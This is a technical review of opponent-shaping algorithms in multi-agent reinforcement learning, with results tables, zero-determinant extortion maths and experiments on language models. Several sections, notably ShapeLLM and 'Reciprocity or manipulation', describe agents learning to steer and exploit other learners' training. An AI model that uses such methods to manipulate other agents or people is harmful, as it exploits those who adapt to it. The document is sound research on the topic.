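By the end of its matches with a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS cooperated in 16.4% of rounds and the learner in 92.9%. To check whether steering caused the learner's cooperation, Lee and colleagues repeated the matches with DUOS playing its final policy from the start. The learner then cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. DUOS's final policy would not have taught the learner to cooperate, so its earlier changes in policy must have. Few other studies of shaping include a check this direct.

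Two copies of DUOS both cooperated in 93.4% of rounds. But when copies met during training, Lee and colleagues gave each the average of their two rewards, so we can't attribute this cooperation to self-interest alone. By contrast, in M-FOS's meta-self-play, each agent maximised only its own return.

### Methods between LOLA and M-FOS

Several methods account for more future updates than LOLA does, but still use some of its derivatives or its access to parameters. Maruan Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2018) trained an agent's starting policy to do well over several later gradient updates. Dong-Ki Kim and colleagues (2021) added the agent's influence on its opponents' updates. In both methods, the agent chooses only its starting policy and then learns naively. Lu and colleagues note that Kim's method reached only seven updates in the prisoner's dilemma, and built a version with exact gradients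 that reached 100. This version learned to start close to tit-for-tat. It earned −1.25 against a naive learner's −1.28, so choosing the starting policy helped the agent much less than choosing every later policy as well.

In *The Good Shepherd*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) instead kept the shaper's policy fixed while the other agent learned. After 50 updates by the learner, the shaper improves its policy, and a new learner starts from scratch. One version differentiates through all 50 updates. The other uses evolution strategies, which add random noise to the shaper's parameters, complete a learning run with each noisy copy, and move the parameters towards the noise that gave the best results. In 12 two-player games, both versions matched the best alternative strategy, and in the prisoner's dilemma they clearly beat it. A fixed policy can therefore shape a learner, as tit-for-tat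 does, but it cannot change once the learner has become cooperative.

Cooijmans and colleagues' method, Meta-Value Learning, keeps gradual updates but changes the loss that the agent descends. The agent learns a function V that estimates its discounted future losses over the rest of both agents' learning:

V(θ₁, θ₂) = L₁(θ₁, θ₂) + γ V(θ₁′, θ₂′)

Here θ₁′ and θ₂′ are the parameters after the next updates, and γ is a discount factor. A neural network learns V from observed learning runs, and agent 1 then follows V's gradient with respect to θ₁. Agent 1 needs the opponent's parameters as input to V, but it can observe θ₂′ and doesn't have to differentiate the update rule that produced θ₂′.

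The effect of the horizon is easiest to see in a game with two stable fixed points, one of which both players prefer. Naive learners converge to whichever is closer to where they start. LOLA only slightly enlarged the set of starting points that lead to the better one. With γ above 0.9, Meta-Value Learning reached the better one from every starting point that Cooijmans and colleagues tried.

In the prisoner's dilemma, Meta-Value Learning earned −0.55 against a naive learner, which earned −2.00. This was almost the same as M-FOS's result in the paper's comparison. M-FOS can jump to any policy between episodes, while Meta-Value Learning moves in small steps, so exploitation doesn't require sudden jumps. A long horizon seems to matter more. The method is hard to scale because V must take both entire policies as input, which is impractical when they are large neural networks.

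### SHAPER's two kinds of memory

Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, distinguish two kinds of memory that a shaper needs. Memory within an episode, which they call history, lets it reward or punish the opponent's recent moves. Memory across episodes, which they call context, lets it notice how the opponent is changing. M-FOS uses separate networks for the two.

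The SHAPER algorithm uses a single recurrent network whose memory persists from one episode to the next and resets only when it faces a new opponent. The network's parameters stay fixed throughout the opponent's learning run, called a trial, and evolution strategies then adjust them to raise the total reward. SHAPER can still change its behaviour during the trial because the network's output depends on its memory.

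A learning opponent usually plays many parallel games and updates from all of them at once, while each copy of SHAPER's memory h contains only one game. SHAPER therefore blends each copy with the average over the batch:

h ← λ × (average h over all games) + (1 − λ) × h

M-FOS had used similar averaging, though Lu and colleagues did not discuss it. Khan and colleagues found that the averaging made M-FOS learn faster in the prisoner's dilemma but did not significantly help elsewhere. They suggest that SHAPER's longer memory already contains the information the averaging provides.

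Each shaper in the comparison trained against naive learners and was then tested on new ones. Each table cell gives the shaper's reward first, per round in the first two games and per episode in the last two. In "prisoner's dilemma in the matrix", agents on a grid collect Cooperate and Defect coins. When two agents interact, the coins they hold determine how likely each is to cooperate.

| Shaper | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies | Coin Game | Prisoner's dilemma in the matrix |
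|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | −0.1, −2.8 | 0.9, −0.9 | 4.6, −3.4 | 22.4, 21.5 |
| M-FOS | −0.6, −2.3 | 0.8, −0.8 | 3.1, 2.3 | 15.5, 23.9 |
| Good Shepherd | −1.0, −1.3 | 0.0, 0.0 | 5.4, −4.2 | 16.2, 24.4 |
| None (two naive learners) | −2.0, −2.0 | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.5, 0.3 | 5.6, 5.6 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, SHAPER exploits the learner almost completely. SHAPER averages −0.1 and the learner −2.8. With the usual payoffs, they would get these averages if SHAPER defected against a cooperator in nine rounds out of ten and both cooperated in the tenth. In the matrix version, both agents earn about four times as much as two naive learners. There, SHAPER steers the learner by limiting what it can experience. It picks up most of the Defect coins during the first 20 episodes, so the learner finds mainly Cooperate coins and learns from cooperative encounters.

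The optimiser again made a large difference. The M-FOS agent in the last column used evolution strategies. When Khan and colleagues trained it with reinforcement learning instead, it earned only 7.4.

To test the memory across episodes, they reset the network's state after every episode. In one experiment, a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma stopped learning after two episodes, and the shaper had to notice this and exploit the frozen policy. SHAPER earned −0.8 a round, and the version without memory across episodes earned −1.25. In matching pennies with two rounds per episode, SHAPER earned 0.5 and the reduced version 0. With 100 rounds per episode both earned 0.5, presumably because a long episode reveals enough about the opponent's current policy. (The paper's results table labels the matching pennies ablation as a loss of history, but the described experiment removes context.)

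Khan and colleagues also argue that the Coin Game is a poor test of shaping. Good Shepherd scored highest there without any memory, because the positions of agents and coins often reveal who has just defected. An experienced agent can also take every coin before a beginner reaches it, so the beginner learns nothing and the high score is little evidence of steering. Khan and colleagues recommend checking first that a new learner can still learn against an experienced opponent.

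### The number of learning runs

These methods need far more opponents than LOLA does, and each opponent goes through a complete learning run. Lee and colleagues count about 2.8 million runs for M-FOS's meta-self-play in the prisoner's dilemma. The gradient-free version of Good Shepherd used 2.56 million runs, 256 for each of its 10,000 updates. DUOS needed 256,000 runs when Lee and colleagues trained it only against copies of itself. M-FOS needed only about 900 in the Coin Game, but each of those opponents learned from many parallel games.

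Fung, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping*, derived an upper bound on the sample complexity of a version of M-FOS that stores its meta-policy in a table. The table needs an entry for every combination of the agents' policies, so they round each number in a policy to a grid to keep the table finite. The number of entries grows exponentially with the product of the numbers of agents, situations and actions. For example, the prisoner's dilemma with one round of memory has five situations and two actions. If two agents each store a value for every action in every situation, they have 20 numbers between them, and ten grid values for each number give 10²⁰ combinations.

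Fung and colleagues could not fit the full table into memory even for single-round matching pennies, so they tested a smaller version that uses only the most recent moves. By their bound, each extra round of history should multiply the required experience by 16, and they report that their experiments with histories of two, three and four rounds agreed. But the bound covers only the shaping of naive learners, and it is an upper limit for a method that learns each table entry separately. Neural networks can generalise between similar policies, which is presumably why M-FOS works in games far too large for the table.

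### More than two players

In *Leading the Pack*, Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023) extended SHAPER and LOLA to games with three to five players. A single shaper among naive learners generally raised the group's total reward, and SHAPER did better than LOLA in most games. The advantage over naive learning shrank as they added players. In every three-player game, SHAPER earned more than the naive learners, but its success varied in larger groups, especially where a majority had to cooperate before anyone benefited.

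Adding SHAPER agents helped in some games and hurt in others. In the prisoner's dilemma, the group did best when about a third of its members were shapers. When shapers formed a majority, they exploited the remaining naive learners so heavily that total reward fell. In Snowdrift, where one player can clear the road for everyone, additional shapers helped because they could more easily get a naive learner to shovel. In Stag Hunt, where more than half the players must hunt together, two shapers coordinated in a group of three but not in larger groups.

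The training took a lot of computation even in these small games. With Souly and colleagues' settings, one generation of evolution strategies required 1,000 learning runs, and every naive player updated 1,000 times in each run.

The Advantage Alignment method avoids the meta-game. According to *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, it changes the ordinary policy gradient so that, after events that were good for the agent, it favours actions that also benefit the others. The formula adds one term per opponent, so it extends directly to larger groups, but the agent must estimate how good each action is for every other player. Lee and colleagues excluded the method from their tournament because their implementation failed their reproduction check.

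### Where resets are realistic

M-FOS, SHAPER and the gradient-free version of Good Shepherd don't differentiate through the opponent's learning rule, but they need to reset the opponent to its starting point, often millions of times. This is easy when the designer owns the opponent. A lab that trains two agents together, for example, can restore either one from a saved copy. It can also download an open model as a stand-in and retrain it repeatedly, if it can guess how the real opponent will train. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* applies the same setup to language models, with the shaper updating only after the other model has updated several times.

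Nobody can reset a competitor's live system or a person in this way. Lu and colleagues suggest that M-FOS could one day shape trading models and recommendation systems. The owner of such a system could train a shaper on copies of it, but an outsider would first have to build a simulated version that learns the way the real one does.

The shaper needs resets only during training. Afterwards, SHAPER and DUOS can face a new opponent once, using only their own observations, while M-FOS still needs access to the opponent's policy in games with a payoff table. Success then depends on how closely the new opponent resembles the training opponents. In Lee and colleagues' tournament, DUOS coped with a naive learner that learned faster than any it had trained with.

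Balaguer and colleagues tested a larger jump, from simulated learners to people. In their game, four participants with unequal endowments decide how much to pay into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a trained agent divides it among them. The agent trained to maximise the participants' average return, using the gradient-based version of Good Shepherd against simulated participants that each made ten updates. The researchers then tested it with 236 groups of four people over ten rounds. It led to higher returns than an equal split, a random split or either of two rules that paid people in proportion to their contributions.

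This is good evidence that a policy trained on resettable simulations can work on people who can't be reset, but weaker evidence that the agent steered their learning. Balaguer and colleagues did not compare it with an agent trained to ignore learning, so a better rule for dividing the money could explain the result. Many participants also dropped out, and the researchers discarded the 39% of responses that were random substitutes for missing players.

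## When does steering produce cooperation, and when exploitation?

M-FOS learned a strategy close to extortion by trial and error. Press and Dyson (2012) had already derived extortion strategies exactly in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*. They proved that a player who remembers only the previous round can fix the ratio in which the two players share the gains from cooperation, whatever the other player does.

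In their version of the game, mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Suppose a player demands three times the other's gain over the mutual defection payoff of 1. The second column of the table gives one strategy that enforces this:

| Previous round | Extortioner's chance of cooperating | That chance, minus 1 if it has just cooperated | Its gain over 1, minus three times the other's gain |
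|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| Only the other cooperated | 7/26 | 7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Press and Dyson's proof relies on a determinant that becomes zero, so they call these zero-determinant strategies. The table gives a shorter proof. Over a long game, a player switches from cooperation to defection as often as it switches back, give or take one switch, so the third column averages zero. The last column is 26 times the third, so it also averages zero, which makes the extortioner's average gain exactly three times the other player's.

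The other player does best by always cooperating. The extortioner then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, so the cooperator averages 21/11, or about 1.91, and the extortioner 41/11, or about 3.73. These match the figures in the paper.

A learner that follows only the gradient of its own payoff raises the extortioner's gain three times as fast as its own. Suppose the learner starts by always defecting, which gives both players 1. If it cooperates once, it loses 1 that round, and the extortioner cooperates in the next round with probability 7/26. If the learner has gone back to defecting, the extortioner then keeps cooperating with probability 1/2 each round, so its cooperation lasts two rounds on average. The learner gains an extra 4 in each of those rounds, so its expected gain is 4 × 2 × 7/26, or about 2.15, which is more than the 1 it lost. Its gradient therefore points towards cooperation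 from the start.

In Press and Dyson's simulations with an extortion factor of 5, such a learner reached full cooperation every time, but they did not prove that it always does. As the factor grows, the extortioner's payoff approaches 4.33 and the learner's approaches 1, which leaves the learner almost no reason to cooperate.

A player that realises the extortioner might change its strategy can instead refuse to cooperate, which lowers both players' payoffs, and hope for better terms. Press and Dyson compare this to the Ultimatum game, and note that refusing is futile if the extortioner is no longer watching.

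Two fixed extortioners do badly against each other. If each one's gain has to be three times the other's, both gains must be zero, and each player gets 1. This helps explain why extortion is hard to sustain once it becomes common. According to *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012), extortionate strategies are not evolutionarily stable and evolve into less coercive ones. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) reports that in large populations, generous strategies that forgive defection replace extortionate ones.

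*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) points out that extortion is more likely to succeed when the two players come from separate populations, such as a host species and the symbionts that live inside it. Extortioners then never play each other. Training a shaper only against naive learners creates the same separation.

### Learning-aware policy gradients

If shaping a naive learner leads to extortion, it is odd that two shapers ever cooperate. Alexander Meulemans, Seijin Kobayashi and colleagues offer an explanation in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, which also introduces a training method called COALA-PG.

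The method corrects an error in how earlier shapers valued their influence on a learner. Suppose a naive learner updates from a batch of B parallel games. Like SHAPER, the COALA-PG agent is a recurrent network that remembers all the learner's episodes and changes its own parameters only after the learner's whole run. The gradient of its expected loss is the average of the following sum over all its actions in all B games:

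Σ ∇ log π(action | history) × (1/B) × (loss in the rest of this episode of this game + losses in later episodes of all B games)

Until the learner updates, an action affects only its own game. The update averages over B games, so a single action has only about 1/B of its usual influence on the learner. But the changed learner then plays in all B games, so the action's effect through the learner matters about as much as its immediate effect.

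According to Meulemans and colleagues' reconstruction, M-FOS's code lacks the factor 1/B on the current episode's loss. With a batch of B = 16 games, M-FOS gives immediate results 16 times their correct weight, and the incentive to shape the opponent nearly vanishes. Treating each game separately has much the same effect, because the agent then doesn't account for its influence on the other 15 games.

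COALA-PG's estimate is correct on average and doesn't require higher derivatives or knowledge of the learner's parameters or learning rule. However, like M-FOS, COALA-PG has to train on many complete learning runs.

Meulemans and colleagues tested COALA-PG on a prisoner's dilemma with ten-round episodes and 20 episodes per learning run. A COALA-PG agent trained only against naive learners first drew them into cooperation, then exploited them towards the end of the run. M-FOS defected from the start and earned less. In a second experiment, three quarters of the training partners were naive and the rest were other learning-aware agents. COALA-PG agents cooperated with each other, while M-FOS agents defected. Lu and colleagues' M-FOS agents did cooperate when they had five-number policies and exact payoffs, so the failure probably comes from how M-FOS weights sampled batches, not from the meta-game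 itself.

When a COALA-PG agent and an M-FOS agent trained together, with naive learners still among their partners, they earned 0.850 and 0.853 a round, respectively. Mutual cooperation would have earned them 1 each, and mutual defection 0. One agent with the right incentive to shape was apparently enough to get the other to cooperate.

The researchers also used CleanUp-lite, a small grid world with a river and an orchard. Agents earn 1 point for each apple, but apples grow more slowly as the river gets dirtier. The game begins with three dirty cells, enough to stop apples from growing. Each agent would prefer the other to clean the river. An agent can also zap its partner, usually freezing it for five steps.

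COALA-PG agents taught naive partners to zap less and to do more of the cleaning than the COALA-PG agents did. The naive partners still earned more than they did with agents trained by the other methods. After training with both kinds of partner, COALA-PG agents zapped each other less and shared the cleaning more evenly than agents trained by the other methods.

### Which partners lead to cooperation

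To find out why the mix of partners matters, Meulemans and colleagues returned to five-number policies and exact gradients in the prisoner's dilemma:

| Training partners | What learning-aware agents learn |
|---|---|
| Naive learners only | Extortion |
| Naive learners first, then another learning-aware agent | Extortion, which then turns into cooperation |
| Learning-aware agents only | Defection |
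| Both kinds throughout | Cooperation with other learning-aware agents |

The evidence for the first row is strong. In 64 runs, the learned policies closely fitted Press and Dyson's formula for extortion, while random policies did not. Agents that started by always defecting also learned to extort. From that starting point, the only useful change is to cooperate sometimes after the other player alone has cooperated, which rewards a naive learner's first attempts at cooperation. M-FOS, SHAPER and DUOS, trained by different methods, also exploited naive learners.

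The way the agents train largely explains the apparent paradox in the second row. When two learning-aware agents meet in this version, each follows its ordinary gradient and treats the other's policy as fixed. Each is in effect a naive learner facing an extortioner, and an extortion policy gives any such learner a reason to cooperate. Both therefore become more cooperative as they learn, without having to calculate their effect on each other's training. This also explains the success of M-FOS's meta-self-play, which moves gradually from naive partners to other M-FOS agents.

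In the third row, all agents update only at the end of a long run, so no agent ever observes another one learning. An agent that always defects therefore gets no evidence that rewarding cooperation would change its partner's behavior.

Naive partners supply that evidence, so mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium when agents train with both kinds of partner. Agents that started by always defecting learned to shape the naive learners before they began to cooperate with each other. Mutual tit-for-tat isn't an equilibrium in this group either, because a slightly different policy steers naive learners faster. The agents that moved away from tit-for-tat still cooperated fully with each other. Their cooperation comes from training that also rewards them for extorting naive learners.

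The proportion of naive partners matters at the extremes. In the experiments with sampled games, having no naive partners led to defection, 75% led to cooperation and 100% led to extortion. We can't determine from these three points how few naive partners would be enough for cooperation.

### Why LOLA agents cooperated

LOLA agents learned to cooperate without any naive learners in the group. Meulemans and colleagues argue that simulated naive learners take their place, because LOLA simulates learning steps that start from the other agent's current parameters.

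After a few steps, the simulated opponent still behaves much like the real one, which is itself a shaper. The gradient then contains incentives both to shape a learner and to cooperate with an agent that already rewards cooperation. After many steps, the simulated opponent behaves very differently from the real one and has adapted to the shaper's policy, so only the incentive to extort remains.

Meulemans and colleagues tested this by varying the number of look-ahead steps from 1 to 20, with 64 runs at each setting. Pairs with a short look-ahead cooperated, and pairs with a long one earned low rewards. To check whether the long look-ahead pairs had just learned to defect, the researchers froze a policy trained with 20 steps and trained a new naive learner against it. The policy extorted the learner into unequal cooperation, so the low rewards came from two agents trying to extort each other.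 As expected, mixing in the ordinary gradient improved the results, though at 20 steps that gradient needed 60% of the weight.

A longer horizon helped the only shaper in the copying game, but here it makes both shapers worse off, so more foresight does not by itself lead to cooperation. However, the explanation covers only the agents' incentives, so it does not account for why LOLA stops finding tit-for-tat when Zhao and colleagues express the same policies in other coordinates.

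### Learners that adapt within an episode

The same research group later removed the separate naive learners. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) relies instead on in-context learning, in which a network with fixed parameters changes its behaviour as it reads more of the history.

Their agents were small recurrent networks that played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Half their games were against another learning agent, and half were against opponents with five fixed cooperation probabilities drawn at random. The agents weren't told which kind of opponent they faced, so they had to infer it from the moves. The fixed opponents can't learn, so they can't be shaped, but they were included to make it worthwhile for an agent to identify its opponent and adapt within the game.

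Weis and colleagues trained agents with a standard policy-gradient method and with Predictive Policy Improvement, which trains a network to predict moves and rewards, uses it to simulate 15 rounds ahead, and shifts the agent towards moves with better predicted results. With both methods, learning agents came to cooperate with each other over ten runs.

They then tested the steps separately:

1. An agent trained only against the fixed opponents learned to find a good reply to each within a single game.
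2. The researchers froze this agent and trained a second one against it. The second agent learned to extort it.
3. Two of these extortioners then trained against each other and became more cooperative, both within games and from one update to the next.

The second step worked less well with Predictive Policy Improvement. Its extortioner earned about 0.9 a round, more than its victim but less than the 1 it would have earned from mutual cooperation. With the policy-gradient method, the extortioner earned about 1.25. The third step was unreliable with the policy-gradient method, and some pairs returned to defection after starting to cooperate. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. Another possible reason is that an agent whose partner always cooperates gets little practice at punishing defection.

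The ablations support the idea that cooperation requires agents to infer who their opponent is. When the researchers identified the opponent at the start of each game, the learning agents defected against each other. They also defected without the fixed opponents, although for Predictive Policy Improvement removing them changed the initial training data too. The first result implies that cooperation that depends on uncertainty about the partner may disappear once agents can recognise each other.

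These experiments show that an agent can shape another without watching its parameters change. The same agent can be a naive learner within a game and a shaper across training. Weis and colleagues see this as a scalable path to cooperation because large sequence models already learn in context from diverse data. Their evidence so far comes from networks with 128 hidden units in one two-player game.

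### Giving weight to the other's loss

All these agents maximise only their own payoff. In *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games*, Qiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) added the other agent's weighted loss to each agent's objective, so agent 1 minimises L₁ + c₁L₂ and agent 2 minimises L₂ + c₂L₁. A positive c represents goodwill towards the other agent, and a negative c represents hostility.

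The agents use SOS to update their strategies on these altered losses, and they adjust c more slowly. Each agent estimates how much the other's c has changed for each unit of change in its own. It then increases its goodwill if it predicts that the other's response will make this worthwhile. When two such agents met, they generally did as well as two SOS agents or better:

| Game | Learned c₁ and c₂ | Losses with learned preferences | Losses with SOS |
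|---|---|---|---|
| Tandem game | 1.00, 1.00 | −0.24, −0.26 | −0.02, 0.02 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.61, 0.65 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Ultimatum game | 1.49, 1.40 | −5.66, −4.33 | −7.01, −2.81 |
| Stag Hunt | 9.26, 9.24 | −3.99, −3.99 | −0.90, −0.90 |

Goodwill is risky if the other agent does not return it. Suppose rider 1 in the tandem game keeps c₁ at 1, rider 2 is selfish, and both take plain gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.1. Their combined force settles at 2/3, while rider 1 keeps reducing its force by 0.067 a step and rider 2 keeps increasing its own by the same amount. Rider 1's loss then rises by 0.133 a step, without limit.

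Adjusting c is supposed to prevent this, but Qiao and colleagues found that it only sometimes works. In the tandem game, their agent reached a Nash equilibrium against SOS, but LOLA exploited its goodwill. In Stag Hunt, it became hostile to every selfish opponent and ended up in the safe but poor equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, it became hostile to competitive gradient descent and did worse than against LOLA or SOS.

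A selfish opponent's c is always zero, so there are no changes to estimate its response from. The published rule then assumes that the opponent will match any change in goodwill one for one. LOLA may well have exploited this default. The method also requires access to the opponent's losses and gradients, so it offers little protection against a stranger.

### Reciprocity or manipulation

Meulemans and colleagues found that the same objective leads learning-aware agents to cooperate with each other and rewards them for extorting naive learners. Their results can therefore be read both as showing how selfish agents discover reciprocity without a central authority and as a model of manipulation, in which an agent learns how another adapts and exploits this.

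Extortion can still leave its victim better off, which supports the first reading. Press and Dyson's learner earns 1.91 instead of the 1 it would get from mutual defection. A fixed extortioner also can't push the learner below 1 in the long run. The two players' gains over 1 always have the same sign, and together they never earn less than 2 a round, so neither gain can be negative.

That guarantee no longer holds if the shaper changes its behaviour while the other agent learns. M-FOS and SHAPER did this, and left naive learners with less reward than they would have received by always defecting. A higher total reward for the pair is therefore poor evidence that steering was good for both.

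A learner is safer if it can make the shaper adapt in turn, as in Press and Dyson's Ultimatum game or in training between two learning-aware agents. An agent that can shape others may still be unable to do this. Meulemans and colleagues expect that COALA-PG would extort even LOLA agents, though they did not run the experiment. The COALA-PG agent would observe many complete learning runs by fresh LOLA agents. No LOLA agent would see COALA-PG's slower updates, so LOLA would be in the same position as the naive learners it was designed to shape.

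## Does it work between language models?

A language model can adapt to an opponent through further training, which changes its weights, or by learning in context, which means responding to the earlier moves in its context window (the text it can read when it answers). Weis and colleagues' small networks learned in context. Only a change in the weights outlasts the conversation. A shaper could try to influence either kind of adaptation, and the experiments with language models differ in which kind they involve.

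### ShapeLLM

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* is about changing the opponent's weights. Its method, ShapeLLM, adapts M-FOS and SHAPER to language models. The transformers used in today's models lack the recurrent memory that SHAPER carries between episodes, so ShapeLLM writes that memory into the shaper's prompt.

Both players' prompts contain the payoffs and the two moves of the previous round. The shaper's prompt also contains running counts of how often each of the four possible outcomes has occurred. Training runs as follows:

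1. The shaper and a naive learner play an episode of 20 rounds, in five parallel games.
2. The naive learner updates its weights with PPO to raise its own reward.
3. They repeat steps 1 and 2 until they have played five episodes, and the shaper's counts carry over from one episode to the next.
4. The shaper updates its weights to raise its total reward over all five episodes, and the counts start again from zero.

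The naive learner's prompt covers only the last round, so it can't detect a longer pattern from its context. Whatever it learns about the shaper must be stored in its weights.

Both players are copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google. The researchers trained only a component that predicts future rewards and low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to a frozen model. Each move is a single token (a short piece of text), such as C or D. A player receives a penalty for producing a token that isn't a valid move, and the reported averages exclude those rounds.

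In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator 0. After training, each pair played 100 more games together. The table gives average rewards per round over five random seeds, or ten for the naive pairs in the last three games:

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper, naive learner |
|---|---|---|
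| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96, 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99, −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98, 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96, 3.96 |
| Cooperative prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88, 2.86 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner earned less than the 1 point a round it could have secured by always defecting. The shaper earned more than 3.67, the most a fixed extortioner could get in this game. The shaper cooperated often at first, cut back sharply, held steady at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and then slowly reduced its cooperation to almost nothing. The averages imply that by the end it was defecting while the learner cooperated in more than 95% of rounds. The learner probably stayed in this position because it had almost stopped defecting, and a policy-gradient learner has to try an action now and then to find out that it gives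 a higher payoff.

In Chicken, two naive learners always settled with one driver swerving and the other going straight, and either could end up in the better position. Early in training, the shaper stopped swerving, which forced the learner to swerve every time.

In the last two games, the same method helped the learner. In Stag Hunt, both players get 4 if both hunt stag, but a lone stag hunter gets nothing, and nine of ten naive pairs settled for hare. Every pair with a shaper hunted stag. For the cooperative prisoner's dilemma, the researchers raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, above the 4 it could get by exploiting the learner. This change raised the learner's reward from 0.10 to 2.86, even though the learner's own payoffs stayed the same.

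The researchers also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs. Cooperation would then have been the shaper's best move whatever the learner did, so in equilibrium the shaper would have cooperated and the learner would have defected.

### Robustness of the ShapeLLM results

Language models favour some letters over others, so the researchers could vary the learner's initial behaviour by changing the letters that stand for the moves. They also tried two other ways of writing the prompt. The percentages in the table are the learner's approximate initial chance of cooperating, playing heads or swerving:

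| Change | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner starts at 75% | 3.99, 0.01 | 0.96, −0.96 | 3.00, 1.00 |
| Learner starts at 50% | 3.95, 0.04 | 0.99, −0.99 | 2.99, 1.01 |
| Learner starts at 25% | 3.98, 0.07 | 0.99, −0.99 | 2.95, 1.05 |
| Payoffs shown as a table | 3.50, 0.53 | 0.94, −0.94 | 2.99, 1.01 |
| Moves listed in reverse order | 3.99, 0.02 | 0.98, −0.98 | 2.77, 1.23 |

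With the reversed order, both models initially chose the first action about 99% of the time. In the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, some runs then never left mutual cooperation or mutual swerving until the researchers added a bonus for exploring. Test games of 50 and 100 rounds gave nearly the same results as games of 20.

The shaper might have won only because its prompt contained more information. To check this, the researchers trained two naive learners and gave one a count of each outcome in the current episode. The counts made no difference in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. In Chicken, the better-informed learner earned 2.60 to its opponent's 1.38, but when the opponent's moves were labelled with different letters, it earned 1.00 to its opponent's 3.00. Its apparent advantage had come from how the two models happened to start. The shaper earned 2.99 against an opponent with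 the changed letters.

Even with this control, the shaper may have beaten the naive learner at matching pennies by learning faster and tracking it, without shaping it. The researchers tuned the shaper's training settings separately for each game, and in matching pennies its learning rate was more than twice the naive learner's. They ran no control in which a naive learner had the shaper's settings. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper's learning rate was only a tenth of the naive learner's, so speed is an unlikely explanation there.

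The tests also used the same pairs of models that had trained together. The researchers describe starting the two models only once, at the start of training, so each shaper apparently faced one continuously learning opponent instead of a series of fresh ones. The results are good evidence that a language model can steer the weights of a particular training partner, but they don't show that it could do the same to a model it hadn't trained with.

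### Steering through action values

Advantage Alignment, the other method that researchers have applied to language models, grew out of an earlier algorithm called LOQA (Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness). Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, replace the opponent's learning step with an assumption about how it chooses actions. An action's value, Q₂, is the total discounted reward that the opponent can expect after taking it. LOQA assumes that the opponent chooses action b with probability

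exp(Q₂(b)) / (sum of exp(Q₂) over all its actions)

Agent 1 can change these values through its own policy. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, an unresponsive agent 2 changes its return by −1 + 1.92d when it cooperates instead of defecting, where d is again how much more often agent 1 cooperates after agent 2 has cooperated. The formula predicts that agent 2 will cooperate 27% of the time if agent 1 ignores its moves (d = 0) and 72% of the time if agent 1 copies them (d = 1). LOQA differentiates this predicted policy with respect to θ₁ and adds the result to agent 1's ordinary policy gradient.

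LOQA doesn't simulate any of the opponent's updates, so it needs neither second derivatives nor a long computation graph. In effect, it treats the opponent as having already adapted to the rewards that agent 1's policy offers. It can't shape opponents that choose actions differently, and it works only with a limited list of actions.

In the Coin Game, LOQA agents averaged 0.30 points per step with each other and −0.05 against an opponent that takes every coin. Unconditional cooperators averaged 0.35 with each other. LOQA trained in two hours, while POLA needed eight to reach similar results. The difference between the methods grew on larger grids, where an agent needs several moves to retaliate. All three LOQA runs met the researchers' strictest standard for reciprocity on grids up to 6 × 6, and two of three did so at 7 × 7. No POLA or M-FOS run met it on grids larger than 3 × 3.

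### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, simplified LOQA until only a change to the advantage was left. A positive advantage means that an action did better than usual in that situation, and ordinary policy gradients make such actions more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces agent 1's advantage in round t, A₁(t), with

A₁*(t) = A₁(t) + βγ × (Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k) over all earlier rounds k) × A₂(t)

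Here γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the shaping. The product arises because agent 1 wants the opponent to repeat the actions that made earlier rounds go well for agent 1. It can encourage this by treating the opponent well in later rounds, so that the opponent benefits from having taken those actions.

If earlier rounds went well for agent 1, the sum is positive, and the added term pushes agent 1 towards actions that benefit agent 2 and away from actions that hurt it. If earlier rounds went badly, the sum is negative and the term has the opposite effect.

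A worked example shows how this leads to reciprocity. Suppose two agents in the original prisoner's dilemma cooperate half the time whatever has happened, so each averages −1.5 a round. Cooperating then has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent that does it and +1 for the other. The table gives agent 1's modified advantage for cooperating in the second round, with β = 2 and γ = 0.96:

| First round | Agent 1's advantage in it | Modified advantage of cooperating now |
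|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | +0.5 | +0.42 |
| Only agent 2 cooperated | +1.5 | +2.26 |
| Only agent 1 cooperated | −1.5 | −3.26 |
| Both defected | −0.5 | −1.42 |

Defecting has the same values with the opposite sign. Agent 1 therefore learns to cooperate if agent 2 has just cooperated and to defect if agent 2 has just defected, which is tit-for-tat. If the weight β is below about 1.1, agent 1 instead learns to defect even after mutual cooperation. The first round has no past to multiply by, so the first push is towards defection, and it reverses only once the other agent begins to reciprocate.

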